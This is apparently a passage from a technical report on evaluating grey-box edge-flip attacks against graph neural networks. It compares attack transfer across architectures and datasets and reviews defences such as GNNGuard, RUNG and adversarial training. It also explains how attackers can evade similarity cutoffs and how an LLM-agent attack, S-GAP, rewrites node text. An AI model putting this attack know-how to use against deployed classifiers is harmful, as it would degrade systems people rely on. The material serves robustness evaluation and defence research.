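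Much of this variation cancels out if the evaluator calculates the drop in accuracy for each trained victim and then averages the drops. Suppose three victims have clean accuracies of 79.0%, 82.0% and 84.5%, and perturbed accuracies of 69.3%, 71.8% and 74.6%. The clean accuracies differ by up to 5.5 points, but the drops are 9.7, 10.2 and 9.9 points. The attacker has to train a new surrogate and repeat the search for each split, because the training labels change.

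Very small error bars are worth checking. Xu and colleagues report a clean misclassification rate of 18.2% on Cora, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points over five runs that they describe as using different splits. Drawing 1,000 random test papers from Cora should by itself make the rate vary by about one point. The runs may have shared a test set, in which case the error bars leave out most of the uncertainty.

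### A curve over budgets

Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of defended image classifiers can change with the budget, and they recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets. The results of Xu and colleagues on Cora show what a single budget can hide. The table gives misclassification rates under PGD for an ordinary GCN and for one trained against attacks with a 5% budget:

| Attack budget | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
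|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 18.1% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 36.7% | 40.2% |
| GCN trained against 5% attacks | 18.2% | 22.0% | 32.1% | 36.2% | 40.1% |

The special training reduces error by 5.9 points at a 5% budget, but by only 0.6 points at 10% and almost nothing at 20%. A paper that tested only at the 5% budget used in training would report a large gain in robustness.

The ordinary GCN's row also shows that a 5% budget of flips causes 44% of the drop in accuracy that a 20% budget causes. Doubling a budget therefore doesn't double the drop, and dividing the drop by the number of flips favours attacks with small budgets.

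Plotting accuracy against budget takes little extra work for a greedy attack, because the first 100 flips of a 271-flip attack are the same flips it would make with a budget of 100. PGD has to run again for each budget. Some researchers summarize the curve by the area under it, but Cinà and colleagues point out that this area depends on clean accuracy. A model that starts 5 points higher than another and loses exactly as much accuracy at every budget would look more robust.

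An attacker can leave part of the budget unused, so the best possible attack never gets weaker as the budget grows. A real grey-box attack can get weaker, because it chooses the extra flips using the surrogate rather than the target model. In tests by Ngo and colleagues against GraphSAGE on OGB arXiv, PR-BCD's success rate fell from 24.7% with two flips to 22.0% with three. A drop of this size is within the noise, but a large one suggests a fault in the search.

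### Signs of a faulty test

Some faults are easy to detect by rerunning part of the experiment:

| Sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The victim's predictions on the clean graph differ before and after the attack | The code retrained the victim or left dropout on |
| No prediction changes, even with a very large budget | The victim is still using a stored copy of the old Â |
| The attack picks different flips when the test labels are scrambled | The attack uses the test labels |
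| The surrogate and the victim give identical scores for every node | They share a random seed, so the surrogate is a copy of the victim |

Accidentally retraining the model on the changed graph turns an evasion test into a poisoning test. The survey by Jin and colleagues uses one formula for both kinds of attack, which differ only in whether the model's weights come from training on the clean graph or the changed one. In code, the difference can be a single argument to the training function. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, retraining raised the misclassification rate under Meta-Self on Cora by about seven points. The accuracy tables in the survey by Jin and colleagues are all for poisoning, so readers who copy those numbers as evasion results make the same mistake.

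Storing the scaled adjacency matrix Â has the opposite effect, making the victim appear perfectly robust. Some graph-learning software can store Â after the first run to save time. With this setting, the victim keeps using the original graph after the edges change, like the model with a memorised graph in the proof by Gosch and colleagues.

To test for leaked labels, the evaluator replaces the true test labels with random ones before the attack starts and keeps the random seed the same. A grey-box attack doesn't use the true test labels, so it must return the same edge flips. If the code isn't available, the number of repaired nodes (those misclassified before the attack but classified correctly after it) is weak evidence. An attacker with true labels has no reason to target nodes that are already misclassified, so an attack that causes hundreds of new misclassifications and repairs almost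 no nodes may have used those labels.

A shared random seed unintentionally gives the attacker the victim's weights. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked ProGNN, a defended network, and retrained it on the changed graph, their edge flips at first worked only if the retrained model used the same seed.

It is harder to detect when an attacker produces several changed graphs and reports only the one on which the victim does worst. If the victim's accuracy on 20 graphs averages 72%, with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest accuracy will be around 70.1%. Reporting that graph adds almost two points to the drop without any improvement in the attack. It may be unclear from a paper whether this happened. The pseudocode by Xu and colleagues keeps the random draw with the best attack loss, but their description of the experiments refers to the highest misclassification rate. Only a white-box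 attacker, like theirs, may use the victim to choose among the graphs.

The scoring line in Ngo and colleagues' printed algorithm gives a target a score of 1 if the victim model still classifies it correctly, and the algorithm then calls the average score the success rate. An attack that succeeded on 30% of targets would therefore be reported as 70% successful. Their text instead counts a misclassification as a success, and their reported rates generally rise with the budget, so the mistake is probably only in the printed algorithm.

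## How attacks fare against models the attacker has not seen

A grey-box attack works only if the edge flips chosen using a surrogate model also fool the victim model, which may have a different design. The most detailed evidence comes from the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, who ran the same attacks against several designs using the same procedure. All success rates below are for evasion unless marked as poisoning.

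### How the benchmark works

The benchmark is transductive, and its attacks are targeted. It covers three homophilous citation networks (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed), two heterophilous networks of Wikipedia pages (Chameleon and Squirrel) and OGB arXiv. On the first five, the procedure is:

1. Split the nodes at random into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.
2. Choose the settings of the victim and the surrogate by their accuracy on the validation nodes of the clean graph.
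3. Train the victim and pick 50 test nodes that it classifies correctly, including some with very many edges and some with very few.
4. Attack each target separately with one to five flips, and count how many the victim misclassifies.
5. Do steps 3 and 4 three times on each of five splits.

Each success rate is therefore an average over 15 runs and 750 attacked targets.

The benchmark compares six attacks (Nettack, FGA, SGA, GOttack, PGD and PR-BCD) with the L¹D-RND rule, which uses no model. SGA uses a linear surrogate and the other five use a GCN, whatever the victim is. Even a GCN victim can differ from the GCN surrogate, because the surrogate always sums the values of a node's neighbours, while the victim can sum them, average them or take the largest, whichever works best on the validation nodes.

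Tuning was thorough, with 2,187 combinations of settings for each GCN victim on every split. It accounts for 354,501 of the 453,461 experiments that Ngo and colleagues report. The evasion results on undefended models come from only about 9,000. (The reported total also contains two addition errors. The runs listed in the appendix add up to 432,560, which makes no difference to the results.)

### One flip against a GCN

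With a single flip per target, the attacks fooled these percentages of a GCN's targets:

| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 34.5% | 29.6% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| PGD | 29.3% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| GOttack | 28.5% | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 25.5% | 35.6% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 23.5% | 34.3% |
| L¹D-RND | 13.2% | 15.2% | 10.9% |

On Cora, PR-BCD fooled 241 of 750 targets and Nettack fooled 222. This gap of 2.5 percentage points is weak evidence that PR-BCD is better, because it is smaller than the standard deviation of either attack across runs (3.5 points for PR-BCD and 5.2 for Nettack). The gap between either attack and the simple rule is much clearer.

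Ngo and colleagues also tested a fully random version of the rule, which scored the same 13.2% on Cora. The rule's preference for well-connected nodes therefore did not help on Cora, and an attacker with a surrogate model fooled 2 to 2.5 times as many targets as one who chose at random.

PR-BCD has the largest lead on CiteSeer but is the weakest of the six optimised attacks on PubMed. Its surrogate and the victim are both GCNs on all three datasets, so using the victim's architecture for the surrogate doesn't guarantee a strong attack.

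### Three other designs

The benchmark's other undefended victims pool information from neighbours differently. GIN (graph isomorphism network) adds up the neighbours' values without the GCN's scaling by number of edges. GraphSAGE processes a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours. PNA (principal neighbourhood aggregation) combines several pooling methods, such as the average and the maximum.

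The next table ranks the seven methods from 1 (most targets fooled) to 7, averaged over three citation networks and five budgets:

| Victim | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | PNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 2.20 | 1.27 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| PR-BCD | 2.47 | 3.73 | 3.93 | 4.60 |
| GOttack | 2.87 | 3.27 | 3.67 | 4.07 |
| FGA | 3.40 | 3.60 | 3.00 | 3.87 |
| PGD | 4.93 | 4.93 | 5.00 | 5.93 |
| SGA | 5.13 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 4.27 |
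| L¹D-RND | 7.00 | 6.60 | 6.27 | 3.73 |

Against GCNs, PR-BCD ranked first at every budget on Cora and CiteSeer. Against the other three designs, it fell behind FGA, which takes far less computation on small graphs. However, with one flip on Cora, PR-BCD still led narrowly against GIN (27.5%, versus 26.5% for Nettack) and GraphSAGE (25.1%, versus 22.0%). From two flips upward on Cora, Nettack led against all three of these designs.

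Over all 60 combinations of network, victim and budget, Nettack came first in 36. (The benchmark's main text gives 36 wins out of 48 for two to five flips, but that count includes at least one win with a single flip.)

### How much of the success comes from the surrogate

Ranks hide how much better an attack is than chance. These are the success rates on Cora with two flips:

| Victim | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | PNA |
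|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.1% | 36.3% | 34.4% | 35.3% |
| L¹D-RND | 22.5% | 37.1% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| FGA | 46.1% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| SGA | 44.7% | 34.7% | 33.5% | 40.3% |
| PGD | 48.0% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 40.3% |
| PR-BCD | 53.9% | 40.5% | 35.5% | 43.1% |
| Nettack | 49.6% | 45.2% | 41.9% | 49.9% |

PR-BCD beat random flips by 34 points against the GCN, but by only 4 against GIN and 1 against GraphSAGE. Its 40.5% success rate against GIN is weak evidence that its flips transferred well, because random flips fooled almost as many targets. FGA and SGA did slightly worse than random flips against both GIN and GraphSAGE. Nettack beat random flips by 7 to 15 points on the unfamiliar architectures.

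The surrogate becomes more useful as the budget grows. With five flips on Cora, the rates were:

| Victim | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | PNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 30.4% | 37.7% | 37.6% | 39.1% |
| FGA | 64.7% | 55.5% | 55.3% | 62.8% |
| Nettack | 63.7% | 65.2% | 63.7% | 68.8% |

Against GraphSAGE, three extra random edge flips raised the share of targets fooled by only 3 percentage points, while three extra Nettack flips raised it by 22. Nettack's lead over random flips was at least 26 points against every model design, so most of the information it gained from the surrogate was still useful against those models.

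The one-flip results for PNA should be read with caution because they are unstable and reflect the trained victims more than the attack. On Cora, random flips fooled 29.5% of its targets, more than FGA, PGD, PR-BCD or Nettack did. On PubMed, the L¹D-RND rule fooled 39.3% of PNA's targets with one flip but only 18.3% with two, and the one-flip rate had a standard deviation of 26 points.

Ngo and colleagues attribute PR-BCD's weaker results to differences between its surrogate and the victim models. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also list a GCN as the surrogate for Nettack. Nettack scores edge flips with a simplified linear form of the network, so its choices may depend less on the details of one trained GCN. But SGA also uses a linear model and transferred poorly on Cora, perhaps because it searches mainly near the target. Giving every attack the same surrogate and candidate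 edges could separate these effects.

### Why flips transfer at all

The surrogate and the victim are trained on the same graph, features and labels, so they should associate similar words with each topic. Both also use a paper's neighbours to help classify it. Adding a citation to a paper full of another topic's words is therefore likely to push both models' predictions towards that topic, even if the models weigh the citation differently.

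In the averaging model's first example, a node at 1.0 with neighbours at 0.8 and 0.6 fell to an average of −0.12 after gaining two false neighbours at −1.5 each. A model that adds the scores instead, as GIN does, gets −0.6, so the same two edge flips also change its prediction.

A model that keeps the node's own score separate and gives it half the weight is a rough stand-in for GraphSAGE. The four neighbours average −0.4, so the final score is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.3, which is still correct. The flips lower the score, but the attacker would need seven false neighbours to change this prediction. GraphSAGE was also the hardest of these three designs to fool in the benchmark. On average over all budgets on the three citation networks, Nettack fooled GraphSAGE on 44.8% of its targets, GIN on 48.5% and the GCN on 51.2%.

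Some nodes are also easy to attack whatever the model's design, because they have few real neighbours to outweigh a false one. Random edge flips succeed more often on these nodes too, so part of an attack's success rate does not depend on transfer from the surrogate.

Ngo and colleagues suggest a cause only for their own simple rule, which is that connecting a target to a hub, a node with many edges, distorts the information that reaches the target. At a budget of five flips, a version of the rule that only added edges often did better than the full rule, which fits this explanation. A more direct test of transfer would check whether the same flips cause the same targets to be misclassified across model designs, since two victim models can have equal error rates but fail on different nodes.

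### Heterophilous graphs reverse the ranking

Nettack's advantage disappears on Chameleon and Squirrel. The table shows success rates with one flip:

| | Squirrel, GCN | Squirrel, GraphSAGE | Chameleon, GCN | Chameleon, GIN | Chameleon, GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 69.9% | 36.3% | 58.0% | 27.7% | 20.4% |
| FGA | 62.4% | 30.8% | 62.4% | 40.9% | 28.9% |
| SGA | 52.0% | 34.0% | 45.5% | 28.0% | 27.6% |
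| PGD | 47.7% | 30.3% | 44.0% | 35.1% | 24.8% |
| L¹D-RND | 24.9% | 13.6% | 21.9% | 18.1% | 13.5% |
| GOttack | 13.3% | 24.0% | 23.5% | 20.4% | 24.7% |
| Nettack | 1.9% | 19.1% | 3.1% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

Extra edge flips hardly helped Nettack. With five flips, it fooled the GCN on 2.1% of targets in Squirrel and 6.3% in Chameleon. The benchmark's text ranks it second from last on heterophilous graphs, but in the evasion tables it comes last in 24 of 25 combinations of graph, victim and budget.

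The benchmark does not explain this failure. GOttack, which scores flips in the same way as Nettack, was usually the second worst, so the scoring is a likely cause. The scoring uses the GCN's scaling, which favours new neighbours with few edges. L¹D-RND instead connects targets to hubs, and with two or more flips it beat both attacks on all five victims. With five flips on Chameleon, it was the strongest method against GIN (62.9%) and GraphSAGE (49.5%). Hubs may be better false neighbours on these graphs.

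A single edge flip does a surprising amount of damage on Chameleon and Squirrel. These graphs have about 32 and 83 edges per node, respectively, so the averaging model predicts little effect. One possible explanation is that the victim models are less confident on these graphs, so small changes can change their predictions.

Ngo and colleagues conclude that the first flip does more damage on heterophilous graphs, while later flips add more on homophilous ones. With one flip, their averages over all attacks are 34.0% on heterophilous graphs and 27.8% on homophilous ones. With five flips, the averages are 46.9% on heterophilous graphs and 52.2% on homophilous ones. However, the 34.0% combines evasion with poisoning. Under evasion alone, the tables give averages on heterophilous graphs of 29.8% with one flip and 43.7% with five.

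The victim models also differ between the two kinds of graph, because PNA was too slow to test on either heterophilous graph and GIN was too slow on Squirrel. A comparison limited to GCNs under evasion still supports the first half of the conclusion. In that comparison, flipping one edge fooled an average of 38% of targets on the heterophilous graphs and 28% on the citation networks across the seven methods.

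### Only three attacks finished on OGB arXiv

Ngo and colleagues stopped any test that took over 120 hours. On OGB arXiv, only SGA, PR-BCD and L¹D-RND finished, and only against a GCN and GraphSAGE. Nettack, for example, had a measured time of about 21 minutes per target, so attacking 50 targets in each of three runs would take about 52 hours with one flip per target. Tests with larger budgets would add to that.

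| | GCN, 1 flip | GCN, 5 flips | GraphSAGE, 1 flip | GraphSAGE, 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 36.7% | 58.7% | 40.7% | 71.3% |
| PR-BCD | 23.3% | 39.3% | 20.7% | 28.0% |
| L¹D-RND | 16.0% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 34.7% |

SGA was the most successful attack at every budget. Its linear surrogate is more similar to a GCN than to GraphSAGE, yet GraphSAGE misclassified more of the target nodes under SGA than the GCN did, so similarity between the surrogate and the victim is not a reliable guide to success. PR-BCD did worse than L¹D-RND against GraphSAGE at every budget above one edge flip.

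In white-box tests by Geisler and colleagues, where the attacks had access to the victim, PR-BCD did far better than SGA against a GCN on arXiv at the smallest budget. The two studies used different targets and budgets, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But the reversed order suggests that a strong white-box attack can lose its advantage when it has to work through a surrogate.

The arXiv results are also less certain than the others. They come from three runs on one split, so the reported spreads don't include variation between splits.

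### How the choice of targets changes the result

Vulnerability falls sharply as a node's number of edges rises. Ngo and colleagues averaged the error rates of the four undefended designs under Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD:

| Edges at the target | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88% | 79% | 61% | 50% | 31% | 47% | 6% |
| CiteSeer | 84% | 71% | 47% | 26% | 35% | 19% | 0% |

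The budget behind these averages is not stated, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rates. The decline is uneven above about nine edges, where the rates vary widely between tests. The benchmark's main text gives error rates of only 5% to 28% for the highest-degree targets, but those figures come from poisoning attacks.

The same attack can therefore appear stronger or weaker depending on the mix of targets. With one edge flip on PubMed, Nettack made a GCN misclassify 33.7% of the benchmark's targets, but about 58% when Ngo and colleagues chose targets without regard to their number of edges. On Cora, the same change in targets raised the rate from 29.6% to about 37%.

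The choice of target nodes can change which attack ranks first. Against GCNs, Nettack has the best average rank, 2.2, and FGA's is 3.4. Without the targets chosen by degree, FGA leads with 2.4 and Nettack falls to 3.4. Many earlier comparisons used targets chosen by margin and at random, so their rankings may not hold for well-connected nodes.

The mix of targets may also limit the success rate. Against a GCN on PubMed, the rates for Nettack, FGA and GOttack all level off between 58% and 60% at four or five edge flips. This would happen if about 20 of the 50 targets were nearly immune at these budgets. In that case, a better attack could hardly raise the score, and the benchmark would understate differences between strong attacks.

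### Tuned and untuned victims

Many studies attack a victim model whose settings are fixed rather than tuned. Ngo and colleagues repeated their tests on such models and found that tuning the victim can raise or lower an attack's success rate. For evasion attacks on the citation networks, the largest changes in their table are a rise of 15 points and a fall of 18.

Tuning the victim model can raise or lower an attack's success rate. PGD with four edge flips fooled 59.6% of the targets of a tuned GCN on Cora, compared with about 44% for an untuned one. On PubMed, Nettack with four flips fooled 42.9% of the targets of a tuned GraphSAGE, compared with about 59% for an untuned one. A paper that skips tuning can therefore overstate or understate the danger, and the direction is hard to predict.

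Tuning the victim model also affects how attacks compare with simple controls. Against untuned GraphSAGE victims, L¹D-RND had an average rank of about 3.6, in the middle of the field. Against tuned ones, its average rank worsened to 6.3. An evaluator who attacked only untuned models might wrongly conclude that optimised attacks are hardly better than simple rules.

### The missing test of global attacks

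The benchmark doesn't show how well global attacks work in the grey-box setting. A global attacker can ignore well-connected nodes and use the shared budget on easy ones, so success rates on a fixed mix of targets can't predict the fall in overall accuracy. The attacker also has to rely on thousands of pseudo-labels, many of them wrong.

Other studies cover parts of this question. The *Graph Robustness Benchmark* used inductive splits and global attacks, but its attackers inserted new nodes. Gosch et al. and *EvA* tested global edge attacks on nodes unseen in training, but gave the attacker access to the victim's parameters or predictions. A comparably large test of the whole question would need to combine edge flips, a shared budget, inductive splits and several victim designs, and give attackers access only to a surrogate model.

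Attacks found by methods such as EvA could transfer especially poorly, because these methods search through many combinations of edge flips and may find sets that exploit peculiarities of one trained surrogate.

### Networks with several kinds of nodes and edges

Two other attacks from 2026 were tested for transfer to different kinds of victim. Blackknife, by Gao and colleagues, targets heterogeneous networks, which contain several types of nodes or edges, such as a bibliographic network that links papers to their authors and journals. The term is unrelated to "heterophilous".

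Blackknife joins the few edges that its attacker can see into one small graph and trains a surrogate model on that graph. The surrogate has a separate weight matrix for each type of edge. The attack then assigns fractional values to possible swaps of one edge for another and adjusts these values with projected gradient steps. A budget of c swaps allows 2c edge flips.

Between these steps, the attack trains a second classifier to distinguish clean neighbourhoods from altered ones, and uses it to favour swaps that are harder to detect. A further penalty depends on how similar the nodes' features are.

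Even a surrogate with such a narrow view can learn something useful. Gao and colleagues prove that in a linear version of their model, repeated mixing within the visible neighbourhood converges to a fixed weighted average of the features there. If all the weights are 1 and the target has three neighbours, the target's own features make up 40% of the average and each neighbour's make up 20%, so swapping one neighbour replaces a fifth of it. The proof doesn't show that a real victim will respond in the same way, because the victim also uses the neighbours' other edges. Blackknife succeeded against real victims in tests, but it used the targets' true labels, so its attacker is not simply a weaker version of the grey-box one.

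### Graph language models

*S-GAP* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that combine a graph with a large language model and so use each node's text as well as its links. The paper calls its setting "strict black-box", but the attacker sees the clean graph and the training labels and cannot query the victim, which matches the grey-box attacker in this report.

S-GAP can insert new nodes or modify existing ones. In the second case, it rewrites the target's text and adds or removes edges at the target. Three language-model agents cooperate in a loop:

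1. A planner decides which part of the target's meaning to preserve and which misleading content to introduce.
2. An attack agent turns the plan into several combinations of new text and edge changes, and tests each one on a surrogate graph neural network.
3. A main agent reviews the results and either asks for a revised plan or stops.

New neighbours come from a pool of nodes whose text is least similar to the target's. The score for each combination is the fall in the surrogate's confidence in its original prediction:

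score = p_clean(c) − p_attacked(c)

Here c is the class the surrogate predicts on the clean graph, so the attacker doesn't need the target's true label. If the surrogate's confidence in c falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the score is 0.5.

The edge flips have to transfer from an ordinary graph neural network to a model that uses a language model, which is a bigger change of design than from a GCN to GraphSAGE. Li and colleagues report that S-GAP improved the success rate by an average of 7.02% over the strongest competing attacks, across four datasets and three victim models. That average covers both inserted and modified nodes. Because S-GAP always writes or rewrites text as well, the average doesn't show how well the edge flips would transfer alone. Measuring that would require a test that leaves every node's text unchanged.

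## Testing models that have defences

When a grey-box attack fails against a defended model, the model may be robust, or the attacker may have tried only the kind of edge changes that the defence catches. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to know how the defence works and try to get around it.

### What attackers' edges look like

Most defences exploit a pattern in the edges that attacks change. Attacks mostly add edges, because deleting one can only remove support for the correct class, while an added neighbour can give strong evidence for a wrong one.

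The added edges also tend to join nodes with little in common. On citation networks, researchers often measure this with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two papers share divided by the number that appear in either. Two papers that have 20 words each and share four score 4/36, or about 0.11. A paper whose words strongly suggest another topic may share none with the target and score 0. A defence called Jaccard-GCN deletes every edge whose score is below a threshold, then runs an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph.

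False edges can also stand out against the graph's overall structure. SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps broad patterns such as dense groups and loses most isolated links between them. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, this design is based on the observation that Nettack's flips mainly affect the fine detail that the approximation discards.

Global attacks also spread their edge flips unevenly. Some nodes end up with more false neighbours than real ones, which is a problem for any defence that assumes most of a node's neighbours are real.

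### GNNGuard weights edges by similarity

Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, apply the similarity idea inside the network. In outline, each layer does the following:

1. Compare the two nodes on every edge, using the cosine similarity of their current lists of numbers.
2. Drop the edges with very low similarity.
3. Divide each remaining similarity by the node's total, so that similar neighbours get larger weights.
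4. Blend the new weights with those of the previous layer, so that the graph doesn't change abruptly between layers.

Suppose a target has two real neighbours with similarities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the attacker adds one with a similarity of 0.05. If the cutoff is 0.1, GNNGuard drops the false edge and gives the real neighbours weights of 0.55 and 0.45. An attacker who knows about the cutoff can choose a node of the wrong class with a similarity of 0.3 instead. GNNGuard keeps this edge but gives it a weight of 0.3/1.4, or 0.21, compared with 0.33 in a plain average of the three neighbours. The attacker therefore has to use a neighbour that is more similar to the target, and that neighbour has less influence than it would without the defence.

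GNNGuard has no way to restore an edge that an attacker has deleted.

Zhang and Zitnik's original experiments on GNNGuard measured poisoning. They report that, under influencer attacks, GNNGuard improved accuracy by an average of 22.6% over no defence across five network designs and four datasets. For one design on Cora, the attack reduced accuracy from 82.6% to 41.0%, and GNNGuard raised it to 66.5%.

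### Soft Median and RUNG change the average

Another kind of defence keeps the edges but combines the neighbours' values in a way that is harder to distort. When the model averages these values, a neighbour's pull on the result grows with its distance from the others, so an attacker benefits from choosing extreme neighbours. Using a median reduces this benefit because every value has the same pull, however far away it is.

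The Soft Median, by Geisler and colleagues, first finds the median of the neighbours' values for each feature. It then takes a weighted average in which a neighbour's weight is proportional to

exp(−distance from the median / T)

A small T gives nearly all the weight to the neighbours closest to the median, and a very large T gives an ordinary average. Unlike an exact median, the formula changes smoothly, which makes the network easier to train.

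RUNG, the method in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, goes further and lets the pull fall to zero. It uses a penalty that rises with the distance y between two nodes but becomes flat at a cutoff γ:

penalty = y − y²/(2γ) if y < γ, and γ/2 otherwise

The pull is the slope of this penalty, which is 1 − y/γ below the cutoff. A neighbour at or beyond the cutoff has no influence. RUNG repeats the calculation several times, updating the weights as the nodes' values change. Each weight depends only on the two nodes that the edge joins.

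The averaging model shows the difference. The target again has a score of 1.0 and neighbours at 0.8 and 0.6, and the attacker adds false neighbours at −1.5. The table uses T = 0.5 for the Soft Median and a cutoff of 1 for a simplified RUNG that starts from the target's own score:

| False neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.51 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −1.50 |
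| Soft Median | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.72 | −1.48 |
| RUNG | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With two false neighbours, the average gives the wrong class and the other three methods give the right one. With four, the false scores outnumber the real ones, and both medians are further on the wrong side than the average.

The median also drifts before it fails, from 0.80 to 0.60. The RUNG paper calls this drift estimation bias and says it causes the large accuracy losses of Soft Median and similar methods at higher budgets. The paper measures the bias as the squared distance between a node's combined features on the clean graph and on the attacked one, and reports that it is close to zero for RUNG. An attacker can still use neighbours inside the cutoff. For example, a false neighbour at 0 is 0.8 away from the real ones, so it keeps a pull of 0.2.

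### Adversarial training

The third approach leaves the network's design alone and trains it on attacked graphs. In the notation of Gosch and colleagues, the goal is

min over weights θ of [ max over G̃ in B(G) of the training loss of f_θ on G̃ ]

where B(G) is the set of graphs the attacker may produce. Solving this exactly is too difficult, so training alternates between two steps. The first attacks the current model to produce a changed graph, and the second adjusts the weights to do better on that graph. The model faces a new attack in every round, because flips that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones.

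Xu and colleagues combined this method with self-training when they made a GCN more robust in 2019. They first trained a model normally and used it to predict the labels of all the unlabelled nodes in the clean graph. They then trained a second model on both those predictions and the true labels.

To separate the effects of adversarial training and self-training, Gosch and colleagues trained GCNs on Cora in four ways (normally, with each method alone, and with both) and attacked each model with PGD at a 10% budget. Self-training alone gave most of the gain in robustness. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the model less robust. They found the same pattern with other network designs, datasets and attack strengths.

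In a transductive test, the pseudo-labels include the clean-graph predictions for the test nodes. The second model can partly memorise these predictions, an advantage it wouldn't have on new nodes.

To make adversarial training itself work, Gosch and colleagues switched to inductive learning and a more flexible network called GPRGNN:

softmax( Σ_k γ_k L^k H )

Here H is a table of scores computed from the node features alone, and L is a scaled adjacency matrix. Each power L^k brings in information from k steps away, and training sets the coefficients γ_k (unrelated to RUNG's cutoff). A GCN mixes information across edges in a fixed way that adversarial training can't do much to change, but GPRGNN can learn to depend less on the distances at which false edges do the most harm.

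When attacked on new nodes in Cora-ML, this network lost about a quarter as much accuracy with adversarial training as with standard training. This is stronger evidence than the 2019 result, because the model couldn't have memorised the test nodes and the attacker had access to the defended model.

### The 2026 benchmark's defended models

Ngo and colleagues ran their evasion attacks on undefended models and nine defended ones. They left out adversarial training because it requires a clean graph, which a defender may not have under poisoning. The defender does have a clean graph in an evasion test, so the benchmark does not test one of the more promising defences for that setting.

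GNNGuard was the most effective of the nine on the citation networks. With one flip per target, the seven attacks fooled it on an average of 5.0% of targets, compared with about 28% for an undefended GCN. Its protection weakens as the budget grows. With five flips per target, the average was 17.6%, although this figure combines evasion and poisoning.

The next table gives error rates for targets on Cora under evasion attacks. Earlier tests also included GRAND. It trains on copies of the data with some features randomly set to zero and rewards the model for making the same predictions on every copy. RobustGCN represents each node as a probability distribution and gives less weight to uncertain neighbours.

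| | L¹D-RND, 1 flip | Nettack, 1 flip | L¹D-RND, 5 flips | Nettack, 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 13.2% | 29.6% | 32.1% | 63.7% |
| GNNGuard | 6.3% | 6.8% | 18.7% | 25.1% |
| RUNG | 22.8% | 19.2% | 30.4% | 42.7% |
| GRAND | 34.1% | 12.7% | 72.0% | 51.7% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 12.0% | 23.5% | 30.8% | 55.9% |
| RobustGCN | 15.6% | 28.4% | 35.1% | 61.3% |

GRAND was much more vulnerable than the undefended GCN to L¹D-RND, a simple rule that uses no surrogate. The rule fooled GRAND on 34.1% of targets with one flip and 72.0% with five, compared with 13.2% and 32.1% for the undefended GCN. Testing only Nettack with one flip would miss this weakness, because GRAND's error rate under that attack is less than half the undefended GCN's. The benchmark's text nevertheless describes GRAND as consistently the second-best defence.

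The rule tends to connect targets to hubs, which may do particular harm to GRAND. GRAND adds up features from several steps away, so one link to a hub also brings in the features of all the hub's neighbours. Ngo and colleagues also suggest that defences are designed for flips that follow an optimised pattern.

In the benchmark, L¹D-RND was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 defended evasion settings on the citation networks, but those settings cover only three of the nine defences. In the full tables, the rule was the strongest attack on GRAND in 13 of 15 settings, but it ranked last on average against Jaccard-GCN, RobustGCN and another defence, ElasticGNN. The count is therefore evidence that some defences are especially vulnerable to this rule, not that optimised attacks are generally no better than it.

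### Low error rates without clean accuracy

The attack success rate counts only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack, so an inaccurate model can score well if edge flips can't change its predictions. In an extreme case, GNNGuard removed every edge on Chameleon, and the attack success rate was 0%.

Suppose a defended model ignores edges, so no edge attack changes its predictions, and it classifies 45% of all nodes correctly. An undefended GCN classifies 65% correctly, but flipping one edge per target makes it misclassify a quarter of those nodes. If the targets are representative, the GCN still classifies about 49% of all nodes correctly under attack (65% × 0.75). The defended model would be the worse choice despite its perfect robustness score, even if every node were attacked.

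RUNG's results on heterophilous graphs need the same check. With one edge flip, its average error among targets was 1.7% on Squirrel and 1.3% on Chameleon, against about 18.6% on both Cora and CiteSeer. The benchmark's main text describes RUNG as the best defence on heterophilous graphs, but an appendix interprets the lower error as a sign that RUNG fails to cope with them. Comparing RUNG's clean accuracy with that of a network without edges would show which interpretation is right.

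On Squirrel, GNNGuard misclassified exactly 35.7% of targets under four of the seven attacks, at every budget from one flip to five, whether or not the researchers retrained the model. If the flips had caused these errors, the rate should have varied with the number and choice of flips. The model's predictions probably changed for some other reason between the selection of targets and the test. Running the test with no flips would show whether they did.

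### Attacks that know about the defence

An adaptive attack optimises its edge flips against the defended model itself. The best-known study of such attacks on graph neural networks, by Mujkanovic and colleagues, predates RUNG. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven to attack, usually the most cited in a category. They chose them before running any experiments, so they couldn't favour defences that were easy to break.

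For each defence, they compared two attackers on Cora-ML and CiteSeer. The non-adaptive attacker found edge flips on an ordinary GCN and applied them to the defended model, as a grey-box attacker with an undefended surrogate would. The adaptive attacker knew the model, its weights, the data and the defence. Before the attacks, the researchers tuned each defence for robustness, because many did poorly with their designers' settings, and tuned the undefended baseline GCN in the same way.

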